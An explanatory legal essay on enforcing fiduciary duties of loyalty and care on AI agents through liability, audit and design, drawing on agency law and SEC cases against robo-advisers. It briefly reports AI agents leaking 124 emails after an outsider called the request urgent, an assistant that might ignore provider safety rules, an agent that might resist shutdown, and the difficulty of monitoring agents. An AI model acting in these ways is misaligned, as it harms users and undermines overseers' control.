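# Enforcing fiduciary duties on software through liability, audit and design

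## Fiduciary duties and how they are enforced against people

A fiduciary is a person or company that must, by law, act for the benefit of someone else, the principal, in a matter entrusted to it. Trustees, guardians, company directors, lawyers and anyone else who acts as another's agent are fiduciaries. Their two core duties are loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to serve the principal's interests and take no unauthorised profit or conflicting role. The duty of care requires the skill and diligence that people reasonably expect of someone in that position. Judges developed these duties over centuries for human beings, whom a court can order to pay and a profession can expel. Companies now offer software that gives similar advice and performs similar tasks, but nobody can sue a program or expel it from a profession.

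For example, a buyer hires a broker to find a house and negotiate the price. She likes the house he recommends and pays a fair price, but later learns that the seller had promised him a commission for bringing her in. Even if she lost nothing, the broker breached his duty of loyalty, because she was paying for judgement exercised only on her behalf and he had a hidden reason to favour the seller. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* cites a real dispute of this kind, Samba Enterprises v. iMesh, which a federal court in New York decided in 2009. A firm that had agreed to find a business partner for its client made a side agreement with the company it recommended and collected a referral fee without telling the client.

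### Why some relationships carry these duties

Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, traces fiduciary duties to what economists call an agency problem, in which one person hires another to make decisions that affect her welfare but cannot fully observe how he makes them. Detailed instructions do not solve the problem, because they cannot cover every contingency and they waste the expertise she hired him for. She also lacks the knowledge to monitor him properly. Results are a poor guide to his conduct, since a house may fail to sell because the agent was lazy, the owner asked too much or the market fell.

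Paying the agent a share of the proceeds only partly aligns the agent's interests with the principal's. Sitkoff borrows an example from Easterbrook and Fischel, two earlier writers on the economics of law. An estate agent on a 5 per cent commission could raise the sale price by $1,000 with $100 worth of extra effort. He would earn only $50 more in commission, so he does not make the effort, although the owner would have gained $950.

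Fiduciary law leaves the agent free to act and lets the principal challenge the decision afterwards. Sitkoff argues that this works by deterrence, because the agent behaves well if he expects to be held liable for behaving badly. Older judgments describe the duties in moral terms. In Meinhard v. Salmon (1928), Judge Cardozo held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place", which Sitkoff treats as rhetoric, with deterrence as the underlying mechanism. If he is right, fiduciary duties need an agent whom the threat of liability can deter.

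Some roles, such as trustee, director, lawyer and legal agent, carry fiduciary duties automatically. For other roles, courts look at the facts. In Burdett v. Miller (1992), which Sitkoff discusses, a US appeals court accepted that investment advisers are not automatically fiduciaries, but it imposed the duties on this adviser because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy and the plaintiff had relied on knowledge she could not check. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) takes from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel four features that fiduciary relationships share: a useful service that usually needs expertise, the handing over of property or power, a risk to the person who hands it over, and monitoring that would cost that person too much. US states differ over which relationships qualify.

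### What an agent owes

The standard American text on agency law is the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. Courts rely on it heavily, although it is not a statute, and DeMott, who led the drafting, reports that agency law varies little from state to state. Agency arises when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. Whether an agency exists depends on the substance of the relationship rather than the parties' label for it, so a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties will not remove them if the contract in substance lets one side act for the other and under the other's control.

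Cheong, Hua and colleagues group the main duties under six headings in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. The table adds an example of a breach by the house-buyer's broker for each.

| Duty | Main sections | What the agent must do | How the broker could breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 8.01, 8.03 | Act for the principal's benefit; not deal with her as, or for, an adverse party | Sells her a house that he secretly owns |
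| No secret profit | 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party through the position | Accepts the seller's commission |
| Confidentiality | 8.05 | Not use or pass on her confidential information for other purposes | Tells the seller her top price |
| Disclosure | 8.11 | Give her the facts that matter to the job | Keeps back a report of subsidence |
| Care | 8.08 | Show the competence and diligence normal for such agents | Never checks what similar houses sold for |
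| Obedience | 8.09 | Stay within his authority and follow lawful instructions | Bids above the limit she set |

One act can breach several duties. An agent who takes a secret commission both makes an unauthorised profit and fails to disclose it. The duties also last for different periods. After the relationship ends, an agent may compete with the principal but must still keep the principal's secrets.

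### Strict loyalty and reasonable care

DeMott writes that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal cannot show any harm and the agent never expected any. An honest person with a conflict of interest can therefore be in breach. This apparently harsh rule spares the principal from having to prove, for example, what her broker would have recommended if nobody had paid him, which even the broker may not know.

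Strictness also gives the agent a reason to disclose conflicts, because the principal can consent to them. Under the American Law Institute's conditions for consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that he knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement. Her consent must concern a specific act, or acts of a specified type that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause accepting any future conflict is unlikely to qualify. Industry custom is no substitute for consent. DeMott notes that a principal who does not know that agents in a trade customarily deal on their own account does not agree to the practice by hiring one.

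Courts judge the duty of care differently. The agent must act "with the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar ...", and the court compares his conduct with that norm, whatever his intentions. A broker can therefore breach the duty despite doing his honest best, but a bad result is not a breach if his work was competent. An agent who claims special skill must act with that skill. The parties may also agree to raise or lower the standard, and their agreement can be worded more generally than consent to a conflict. Boine observes that courts mostly require proof of injury before they find a breach of the duty of care.

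Boine also reports that many states limit strict loyalty by requiring the fiduciary to have acted intentionally. She quotes the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, which said in Zastrow v. Journal Communications (2006) that disloyalty involves a state of mind and that carelessly drafting a will is only negligence. The court's own example of disloyalty is a lawyer who contracts with a client without fully disclosing that the lawyer will benefit. On this reading, the agent must intend the conflicted dealing but need not intend to harm the client, so the requirement is closer to strict loyalty than it first appears. Accidental bias is harder to classify. An adviser whose faulty spreadsheet happens to favour the products that pay him best has arguably been careless and not disloyal, and software can acquire a similar bias without anyone choosing it.

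### Remedies and sanctions

The ordinary remedy is damages, a payment that compensates the principal for her loss. She has to prove the loss and that the breach caused it. Disgorgement is an order to give up the profit from a breach, even if the principal lost no money. Sitkoff explains that it supports the ban on conflicts, because an agent who stands to lose the hidden profit does better to disclose the conflict and ask for consent.

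A constructive trust gives the principal a stronger claim than a debt would, because the court treats a particular asset in the fiduciary's hands as her property. She can claim the asset, or what the fiduciary bought with it, ahead of his ordinary creditors. In FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners (2014), an agent had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for its clients while taking a €10 million commission from the seller. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the commission belonged to the clients under a constructive trust.

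Courts can also cancel a contract tainted by the breach, and each side then normally returns what it received. They can deny the agent some or all of his fee because the principal was paying for loyal service and did not get it. The principal herself may end the agency at any time, even if this breaks her contract with the agent.

Other sanctions come from outside the dispute. A regulator or professional body can fine a broker or adviser and suspend or withdraw their licence, and a court or bar authority can disbar a lawyer. Prosecutors may bring charges for fraud or bribery. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also lists reputational harm and social stigma among the means of enforcement.

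Nearly all of these depend on the wrongdoer having something to lose:

- Damages, disgorgement, fines and lost fees need assets, or at least income or an insurer.
- A constructive trust needs an identifiable piece of property.
- Suspension and disbarment need a licence.
- Reputation matters to someone who wants a career, and prison to someone who values liberty.

Cancelling the contract and dismissing the agent are exceptions because they undo the transaction and end the relationship. They can protect the principal from further harm even when the agent has no assets, though the agent may lose little as a result.

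In professional firms, fiduciary duties can be enforced against the firm and the individual at the same time. DeMott explains that a brokerage firm is usually the client's agent, and the individual broker is a subagent who owes duties to both the client and the firm. The client can sue the firm for money while a regulator takes away the broker's licence.

These rules apply in common-law countries, chiefly England and the countries that inherited its legal system, including the United States. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany have no single body of fiduciary law and no close equivalent of the constructive trust. Their codes attach comparable duties to particular contracts and offices. Section 667 of the German Civil Code, for instance, requires a person who carries out a task for another to hand over whatever he obtains from it, and German courts apply this rule to secret commissions.

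### When the agent is software

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a user's goal by choosing and taking steps itself. If a user asks it to rearrange an afternoon's meetings around a dental appointment, it can read the calendar, find the clashes, draft messages to the people affected and propose new times. OpenAI's Operator, an early example from January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. The user gives up much the same kind of control as the house-buyer, because she sets the goal and leaves the means to an agent she cannot easily watch.

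Several companies help build and run such a program. A model developer trains the underlying model, which shapes how it tends to respond. A host runs the model on its computers and may filter its inputs and outputs. An application builder turns the model into a product by connecting it to memory and outside tools and writing the system prompt, a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the model receives before the user's message. Tool suppliers provide the search, booking and payment services that the agent uses. One company may fill several of these roles, and the one that offers the finished system to users is the deployer. Which of these companies owes the user fiduciary duties is disputed.

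Cheong and colleagues identify a difference between human and AI agents that is more fundamental than the number of companies involved. A seller can tempt a human broker, and an employer can give him orders, but neither can directly change how he reasons. The provider of an AI agent, meaning the developer or deployer with whom the user deals, does this through training, instructions and filters.

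American law does not at present treat computer programs as agents. A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, classes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the drafters wrote "at present", and that a number of scholars reject the position. But reclassifying programs as agents would not make the sanctions work, because a program has no savings, licence, career or liberty that a court or regulator could threaten to take away. A program can still be dismissed, either by a user who stops using it or by an operator who switches it off. Kolt warns that this may be costly where much depends on the system. The threat of dismissal also may not make the program behave better.

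A fund held in the program's name might compensate users, but the program would have no reason to care about losing it. Kolt considers programming an agent to care about its own money, but cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent with its own finances would have interests that compete with its user's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Threats also cannot prevent the many failures that have nothing to do with motive, such as a customer-service program misstating a refund policy because it lacks competence.

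A better objection is that companies are not people either, yet the law sanctions them. Kolt credits the point to Lawrence Solum, who wrote on legal personhood for AI in 1992. A company, however, acts through directors, employees and owners, who lose money or jobs when a court rules against it. An AI agent does not act through people in this way; the people involved work for the firms that make and run it. Penalties in training change how a model behaves and could be called a kind of sanction, but the developer decides whether to apply them and for what, so legal pressure has to reach the developer.

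Fiduciary duties can still be enforced on software through liability, audit and design. Liability makes the companies behind the agent pay for disloyal or careless software. In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines it against stated criteria, which gives outsiders information about it. Where customers or regulators insist on a certificate, the audit also affects the company's access to the market. Design limits what the program can see and do. For example, an agent that has no information about which seller pays a commission cannot use that information to choose between two houses.

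## Which company owes the duties when software does the work

A program cannot owe a duty, so a user harmed by disloyal software must find a company that owed her one. Suppose she asks a general-purpose assistant to help her choose a mortgage, and it steers her to a lender that pays the assistant's provider. The provider will probably argue that it sold her access to software and never agreed to act for her, and that argument may well succeed. Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational assistants currently have no fiduciary duty to their users and could put an advertiser's interests first without the user's knowledge.

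A company may owe the user fiduciary duties on any of four grounds: it already holds a fiduciary role, it has agreed to act for her, a court infers a relationship of trust from the facts, or a statute imposes the duty.

### Four ways to bind a company

A company that already holds a fiduciary role keeps its duties when it hands the work to software. If a law firm uses a program to draft a client's will, the client has to show only that the firm is her lawyer and that the will was part of the job to establish that the firm owes her these duties. Investment advisers that replace human staff with software also keep their duties. Most developers of general-purpose assistants hold no fiduciary role, and they don't take one on just because their products answer medical and legal questions.

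Any company can become an agent by agreement, whether or not it belongs to a profession. The user must show that the company agreed to act for her and under her control. The agreement has to be with the company rather than the software because, as Kolt points out, the Restatement allows only people and organisations with legal capacity to be principals or agents. The provider's best argument is that it supplies a tool. In a 2006 article that Kolt cites, DeMott compared software agents with typewriters, calculators and fax machines, and a typewriter company does not act for the typist. The comparison is less convincing when the provider runs the program on its own computers, can change it overnight and lets it spend the user's money.

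*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of Cheong and colleagues' paper, argues that a user who has ChatGPT look up the cheapest flights has not created an agency, because the software does nothing that affects third parties. In another example, an imaginary literary agency called LitAI uses software to pitch a new author's book to hundreds of publishers, and the company may be the author's agent. A general-purpose assistant may compare flights and then buy a ticket, so its provider could become the user's agent partway through a conversation. Even then the user may gain little, because, as the draft notes, providers use their terms of service to require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap their liability.

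Courts can also infer fiduciary duties from how the parties dealt with each other, as one did for the investment adviser in Burdett v. Miller. Boine reports that some courts have extended the duties to mortgage brokers, mediators, commercial developers of inventions, and even friends and spouses. A software user would have to show that she relied on expertise she could not check and that the company encouraged her to rely on it. This is difficult if the company offers its product for everything from recipes to computer code and warns that the product makes mistakes.

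A statute can impose duties without requiring the user to prove agreement or trust. Cheong and colleagues mention the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and California's Talent Agencies Act, which licenses agents and forbids them to share fees with employers. But legislators wrote these laws for particular trades, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't belong to any of them. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems across trades and gives providers, deployers and distributors different obligations, but it does not impose a general duty of loyalty to the user.

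### Information fiduciaries

In the mid-2010s Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a new category of fiduciary, the information fiduciary, for companies such as Facebook and Google. As Cheong and colleagues summarise the argument, these companies collect, store and use vast amounts of personal data, so they should owe continuing duties like those of a financial adviser who handles a client's assets. Balkin's central demand was that a company should not win people's trust and then use what it learns against them. He did not expect a free social network to owe its users everything that a doctor owes a patient. The Data Care Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress did not pass it.

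Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School argued against the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Facebook was a Delaware company, and Delaware law requires directors to run a business for the benefit of its shareholders. If the company earns its money by holding users' attention and selling access to it, a duty of loyalty to those users conflicts with the directors' duty to shareholders. Kolt quotes their remark that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". They also rejected the comparison with doctors, whose income does not usually depend on marketers trying to reach their patients. A duty weak enough to be compatible with an advertising business would change little, and Khan and Pozen feared that it would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking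 companies up.

Balkin answered that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A company cannot ignore pollution rules to make its shareholders richer, and a legal duty to users would limit directors in the same way. This removes the legal contradiction, but the company would still have a commercial incentive to read the duty as narrowly as a court will allow.

Some companies with shareholders are already fiduciaries, including listed fund managers and banks that act as trustees. Their clients pay them openly, and the duty of loyalty forbids hidden payments from anyone else. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore much stronger against an assistant funded by advertising or commissions than against one funded by subscriptions.

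Users' interests also conflict with one another. Kolt cites Balkin for the view that serving all users of a very large platform may amount to serving the public. If so, the duty resembles public regulation more than loyalty to a particular person.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two privacy lawyers, developed the idea into a duty of data loyalty, which legislators would write into privacy law. It would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Boine quotes their example of Target, an American retailer whose data scientists worked out which customers were pregnant. The customers disliked coupons that revealed this, so Target hid them among irrelevant coupons for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. Hartzog and Richards say this was lawful and had nothing to do with a duty of care, but would clearly breach a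 duty of loyalty.

A legislated duty would answer Khan and Pozen's objection in the same way as Balkin's reply, without requiring a court to find a relationship of trust. Kolt adapts another of Richards and Hartzog's ideas to AI agents, a presumption that an agent's action is disloyal until an explanation shows how it served the user. That extension matters because a duty about data would not cover some betrayals. For example, an assistant can recommend the more expensive mortgage without misusing personal information.

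### Why AI companies may fit better than platforms

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that the information fiduciary proposal failed because it targeted digital platforms, which lack the defined purpose, real delegation and trust-based vulnerability that fiduciary law has always required. Someone scrolling through a friend's photographs has not asked the company to do anything for her. AI companies, by contrast, market their systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and so encourage the kind of reliance that platforms did not.

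Marks would have courts examine how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. He regards the conversation as the new element, because a program can create a duty through its own words. If the mortgage assistant tells the user that it will put her interests first, its deployer may owe her loyalty even though no employee promised it. Erickson similarly bases responsibility on human-like design that signals understanding and competence. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by arguing that the companies that design and deploy the assistant can owe the duty.

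Marks places the duty on the deployer because the deployer put the system in front of a vulnerable user. The duty extends only to what the system took on, so the deployer of a medical chatbot does not acquire all of a doctor's obligations. But within that task, the deployer could not take kickbacks, exploit the user's emotional reliance or sell what she confided, and the system would have to be competent at what the deployer built it to do. Marks distinguishes systems that companies deliberately sell as substitutes for a professional from systems to which users attribute an authority the system never claimed. A general-purpose assistant may come close to either description, depending on the conversation.

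Marks thinks courts can apply this test without new legislation, and that standard terms of service should not be able to disclaim the duties. Providers would still have some control over whether they owe them. If an assistant declines to recommend a loan and refers the user to a broker, a court has little reason to find a fiduciary relationship. Putting a warning above a confident recommendation should make less difference, because the user is still likely to rely on the recommendation. Kolt sees a related danger in holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care, because well-funded developers may then avoid building them and leave the work to companies that do it less safely.

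### Breach without intention

Once a company owes a duty, a court still has to decide whether the software's conduct breached it. Some legal tests depend on what the wrongdoer intended, but Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that present AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. A company could therefore escape liability under those tests by giving the work to a program. Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards, which compare conduct with a norm or ascribe an intention without looking for a mental state. These standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use AI. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

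This helps with accidental bias. If a quirk of training makes the mortgage assistant favour lenders that pay its provider, the user does not have to find an employee who wanted that result. In states where disloyalty requires intent, a court would have to attribute intent to the company or treat the bias as carelessness.

Objective standards vary in strictness, though. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether an AI company has done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of litigating each output. A similar test would suit the duty of care but would weaken the duty of loyalty. A broker who pockets a seller's commission cannot defend himself by showing that he took reasonable steps to limit such payments. Marks reads the essay as applying fiduciary standards where AI performs fiduciary functions, which would preserve the stricter rule. He objects that the essay assumes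 such cases exist without explaining when a fiduciary relationship begins.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe AI conduct as intentional. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. In their view, this treatment serves the practical function of legal personhood without making the program a person. A user who must prove disloyal intent could then rely on evidence of how the agent pursued its goal, as well as evidence of what the company's staff wanted.

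### Several companies behind one agent

A user may also have trouble identifying which company owes her the duty. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law applies to pairs, so even in a long chain of human intermediaries, each link joins a principal to an agent. No single company among those that build and run an AI agent fits the legal description of an agent, and the user has no contract with most of them. If her mortgage comparison favours one lender, the cause could be the developer's training, an instruction from the deployer or a search tool that ranks paying lenders first, and the answer she sees might look the same in each case.

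Outsiders can take control too, because the program cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shapira and others in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. A human agent who did this might have taken a bribe, but the software had nothing to gain, so a search for a hidden payment would find nothing.

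Making the program obey only its user would create another danger. Cheong and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a system that ignores its provider's safety rules to serve the user. Human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, so a provider that blocks a dangerous request has not necessarily been disloyal. A restriction that protects both the public and the provider's profits is harder to judge.

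For these reasons, the program cannot be the user's legal agent, but a company can. *Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the idea that LitAI's software might be a subagent of LitAI. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and put her interests above LitAI's, but the program has no assets and the developer's instructions override the author's. The only plausible arrangement, according to the draft, is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. The author could then sue LitAI alone, however many suppliers it used.

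Kolt also turns to the companies in the end, after examining the usual ways principals control agents. Performance pay works on people who want money, but AI systems "maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", a phrase he quotes from the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can act faster and on a larger scale than people can check. Having people supervise systems that are supposed to outperform them is also partly self-defeating. A second AI system could do the monitoring, but it could fail in similar ways.

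In some respects, software is easier to observe than a person. It can record its actions automatically, and developers can read the intermediate reasoning it produces, although this text may not reflect how it reached a decision. Users and outside researchers have much less access. Penalties are also more likely to work on the software's producer, which may care a great deal about its reputation.

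Kolt would allocate liability according to which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. He prefers this to a test based on control, under which a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less. His criterion suits cases of carelessness better than cases of secret profit. A provider that took a hidden commission may have caused no loss, and a user seeking disgorgement needs to know who received the money.

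### When someone else supplies the assistant

The hardest case is when an employer, bank or shop pays for an AI assistant and writes its instructions, but a worker or customer uses it. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent serves her interests, but she is at best a third party dealing with the airline. Similarly, a customer choosing a coat can expect a shop assistant to be honest, but not to send her to a cheaper shop. Agency law may even make the software's supplier an agent of the business that the person is dealing with. In Mobley v. Workday, a US federal court let a job applicant pursue the theory that a supplier of screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

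Boine discusses the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal that companies offer paid versions of their services, so that they could earn money without being disloyal. She objects that this helps only when the user is also the person affected. A hospital or doctor, for example, may buy a system that helps make decisions about a patient. The patient at least has a doctor who already owes her fiduciary duties and cannot escape them by relying on software. A shopper has no one in that role, and a worker's employer may be acting against her interests.

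Kolt treats this as a question of who the principal is. Human agents can serve several principals if all of them consent, and trustees may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. But he thinks a popular AI system could hardly obtain informed, specific consent from thousands or millions of principals. In his example, one company runs the software that negotiates for both buyer and seller. Every dollar one side gains on the price costs the other a dollar, so the company cannot get the best price for both. It could still keep each side's price limit secret from the other and give both equally good software.

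Kolt also wants AI agents to serve interests beyond the user's, so that they do not help her at everyone else's expense. But a provider could use this as an excuse when a user complains of disloyalty. A limit on harm to others is easier to reconcile with fiduciary duties than a general permission to balance the user's interests against the company's.

Lawyers often deal with people who are not paying them, and their professional rules suggest what a duty could require here. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a company's lawyer must explain to an employee that the company is the client if the company's and the employee's interests conflict. A lawyer paid by someone other than the client must get the client's informed consent, keep the client's secrets and not let the payer interfere with the lawyer's judgement.

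The rule for company lawyers suits a shop's software assistant. The shop would have to make clear that the assistant works for it, but the assistant would not have to recommend a competitor. If the assistant offered to find the best product from any seller, a court that followed Marks could hold the shop to that offer.

A bank does not ordinarily owe its depositors fiduciary duties, so its assistant may promote the bank's own savings account. The case for a duty is stronger if the assistant invites a customer to describe her debts and then tells her what to do. A duty of loyalty could then prevent the bank from ranking the options by its own profit or using what she disclosed to charge her a higher rate.

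An employer's software assistant may need different rules for different tasks. When a worker uses it to do her job, the employer is the principal and its lawful instructions can take priority over hers. When she asks about her pension, an illness or a complaint against her manager, the rule for lawyers paid by someone other than the client fits better, and the employer should neither influence the answer nor read the conversation. Telling her that it does these things would not be enough if she has to use the system at work and has nowhere else to ask. An employer that wants to keep access to conversations could instead have the assistant decline such questions and refer her to an independent adviser.

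## Investment-advice software, where the duties already apply

Companies that provide investment-advice software already owe their customers fiduciary duties, and a regulator enforces them. A robo-adviser is an online service that asks a customer about her savings, goals and tolerance for loss, uses an algorithm to choose a mix of investments, and manages her account with little or no human contact. In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the securities markets, stated that robo-advisers, as registered investment advisers, have the fiduciary obligations of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Because the firm owes these duties and uses the software to perform them, the SEC has not needed to decide whether an algorithm can be an agent.

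### What the firm has to do

The Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Large advisers register with the SEC and most small ones with a state, although a 2002 SEC exemption lets small advisers that work through the internet register with the SEC. Registration puts the firm in a public database, where customers can check its disciplinary history, and subjects it to record-keeping rules and inspections. The Act's ban on defrauding clients also applies to unregistered advisers.

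A registered firm must describe its services, fees and conflicts of interest in a brochure, Part 2A of Form ADV, which it files with the SEC and gives to clients. According to Carlton Fields' *SEC Guidance Seeks Enhanced Disclosures by Robo-Advisers*, a law firm's summary of the SEC staff's 2017 guidance, robo-advisers should consider telling clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and explaining what it does. The brochure's wording matters more than at an ordinary adviser, because clients may never speak to anyone who could explain it.

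The firm also needs written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations, and a chief compliance officer to administer them. Debevoise's *SEC Issues Guidance for Robo-Advisers* (2017) notes that these should cover how the firm develops, implements and monitors its algorithms. The firm should check, for example, that a code change has not made its brochure false.

SEC examiners inspect firms without waiting for a complaint. If they find failings, they send the firm a deficiency letter, which is a request to correct them and not a penalty. In 2021 the examiners published their observations on robo-advisers. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers* reports that nearly all the firms they had examined received a deficiency letter, so registration had evidently not been enough to produce sound controls. The examiners recommended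 periodically testing whether the software was up to date and working as expected, according to the National Law Review.

For more serious failings, the SEC can bring an enforcement case, usually under section 206(2) of the Act, which prohibits practices that operate "as a fraud or deceit" on clients. Despite that wording, the SEC has to prove only negligence, under case law dating back to the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau. This avoids the difficulty Ayres and Balkin raised about software without intentions, because the SEC can show that the firm was careless about what it told clients without having to show that the program had a motive.

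### Software that did not match its description

The SEC (2018) announced its first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018. One concerned Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion. Its tax-loss harvesting service sold investments that had fallen in value so that clients could set the losses against their taxable gains. US tax rules disallow the loss in a wash sale, where the investor buys the same or a substantially identical security within 30 days. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales.

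In its order, *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the SEC found that nobody had programmed the software to do this. Wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or a client asked for a trade, and over about three and a half years they occurred in at least 31 per cent of the accounts using the service. The cost to clients was small. The firm estimated that the wash sales reduced the average client's annual harvesting yield from 5.8 per cent to 5.67 per cent, according to a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*. Still, Wealthfront had made a specific promise about its code, and its compliance programme had no adequate procedure for checking that the promise was true.

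Wealthfront had also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring new clients, and paid more for clients who deposited more. The rules required a written agreement, disclosure to the client and the client's signed acknowledgement, and Wealthfront met none of these requirements. A reader who followed a blogger's link was in much the same position as the house-buyer whose broker had a secret commission. Wealthfront agreed to a censure and a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, as firms usually do in SEC settlements.

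The other firm, Hedgeable, managed about $81 million and published a comparison of its clients' returns with those of two competitors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) sets out how the firm produced a flattering result:

- It counted 22 client accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104 others. It included only accounts that had stayed open and invested for a full calendar year, and clients who stay that long are likely to be those who did well.
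- It estimated the competitors' returns from information on their websites, without access to their actual results.
- It advertised a return of 4.2 per cent a year, which was really the total for two years. The annual figure was 2.07 per cent.

Hedgeable's compliance officer did not know that the firm's social media posts counted as marketing, and so did not review them. The SEC imposed an $80,000 penalty on the firm. Hedgeable had already stopped managing money by then, so the order could do little to change its behaviour, although other firms could learn from it. The case was about advertising, and the SEC would have had the same complaint against a firm with human advisers.

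A later case dealt more directly with how well the software worked. InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023) describes a robo-adviser that allegedly changed how often its software scanned accounts for losses without telling clients. According to the SEC, the disclosure and operating problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The $9 million penalty was more than twice that amount.

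### Cash that earned money for the firm

The Wealthfront and Betterment cases involved software that did less than clients had been led to expect. Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, had a conflict of interest built into its portfolios. Schwab charged no advisory fee, but the software held part of each client's money in cash at Schwab's own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the client.

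Suppose a client has $50,000 in her account and the software keeps $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank pays her 0.5 per cent on the cash and lends it at 3 per cent, it makes $250 a year before expenses. An advisory fee of 0.5 per cent on the whole account would bring in the same amount. She also gives up whatever the $10,000 would have earned in other investments. The bank therefore has a reason to keep more of her money in cash, even if that leaves her worse off.

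Clients could see the cash in their accounts, and Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* notes that Schwab's brochures disclosed that the bank earned income from it. But the brochures also attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", and the advertisements promised no hidden fees. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own analyses had shown that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

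Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, made up of about $52 million in disgorgement and interest and a $135 million penalty. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures, advertising and marketing for the robo-adviser. In a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), Schwab defended the product, saying that investors could choose to avoid an advisory fee by letting the firm hold some of their money in cash. That bargain is legitimate if clients know its terms, but these clients did not know how Schwab had chosen the amount of cash or what it had calculated the cash would cost them.

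The SEC says its examiners' inspection of the Schwab companies contributed to the investigation. The breach would have been hard for outsiders to prove, because an account statement shows how much cash the client holds but not why the firm chose that amount. The most damaging evidence was in Schwab's internal analyses. A federal judge in California dismissed a private class action over the same product six days before the SEC announced its order, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for 186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

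The practice continued after the settlement. In March 2026 the SEC brought a similar case against Ally Invest, a robo-adviser with 79,943 clients and about $1.4 billion under management. From 2019 it offered an account with no advisory fee that kept 30 per cent of the client's money in cash, and for three years it recommended this account by default to new robo-adviser customers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), an outside broker held the cash and deposited it at various banks, including Ally's, which lent it out. The broker then passed part of the interest it received to an Ally affiliate as a rebate.

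Ally had advertised the cash as a buffer against risk. The SEC accepted that the firm considered several factors in choosing 30 per cent, but found that one was replacing the revenue it lost by not charging a fee. Ally did not adequately disclose this until August 2025, more than three years after the Schwab settlement. It had also told clients that it managed their portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a mathematical method for balancing risk against return, but it used the method only for the 70 per cent not held in cash.

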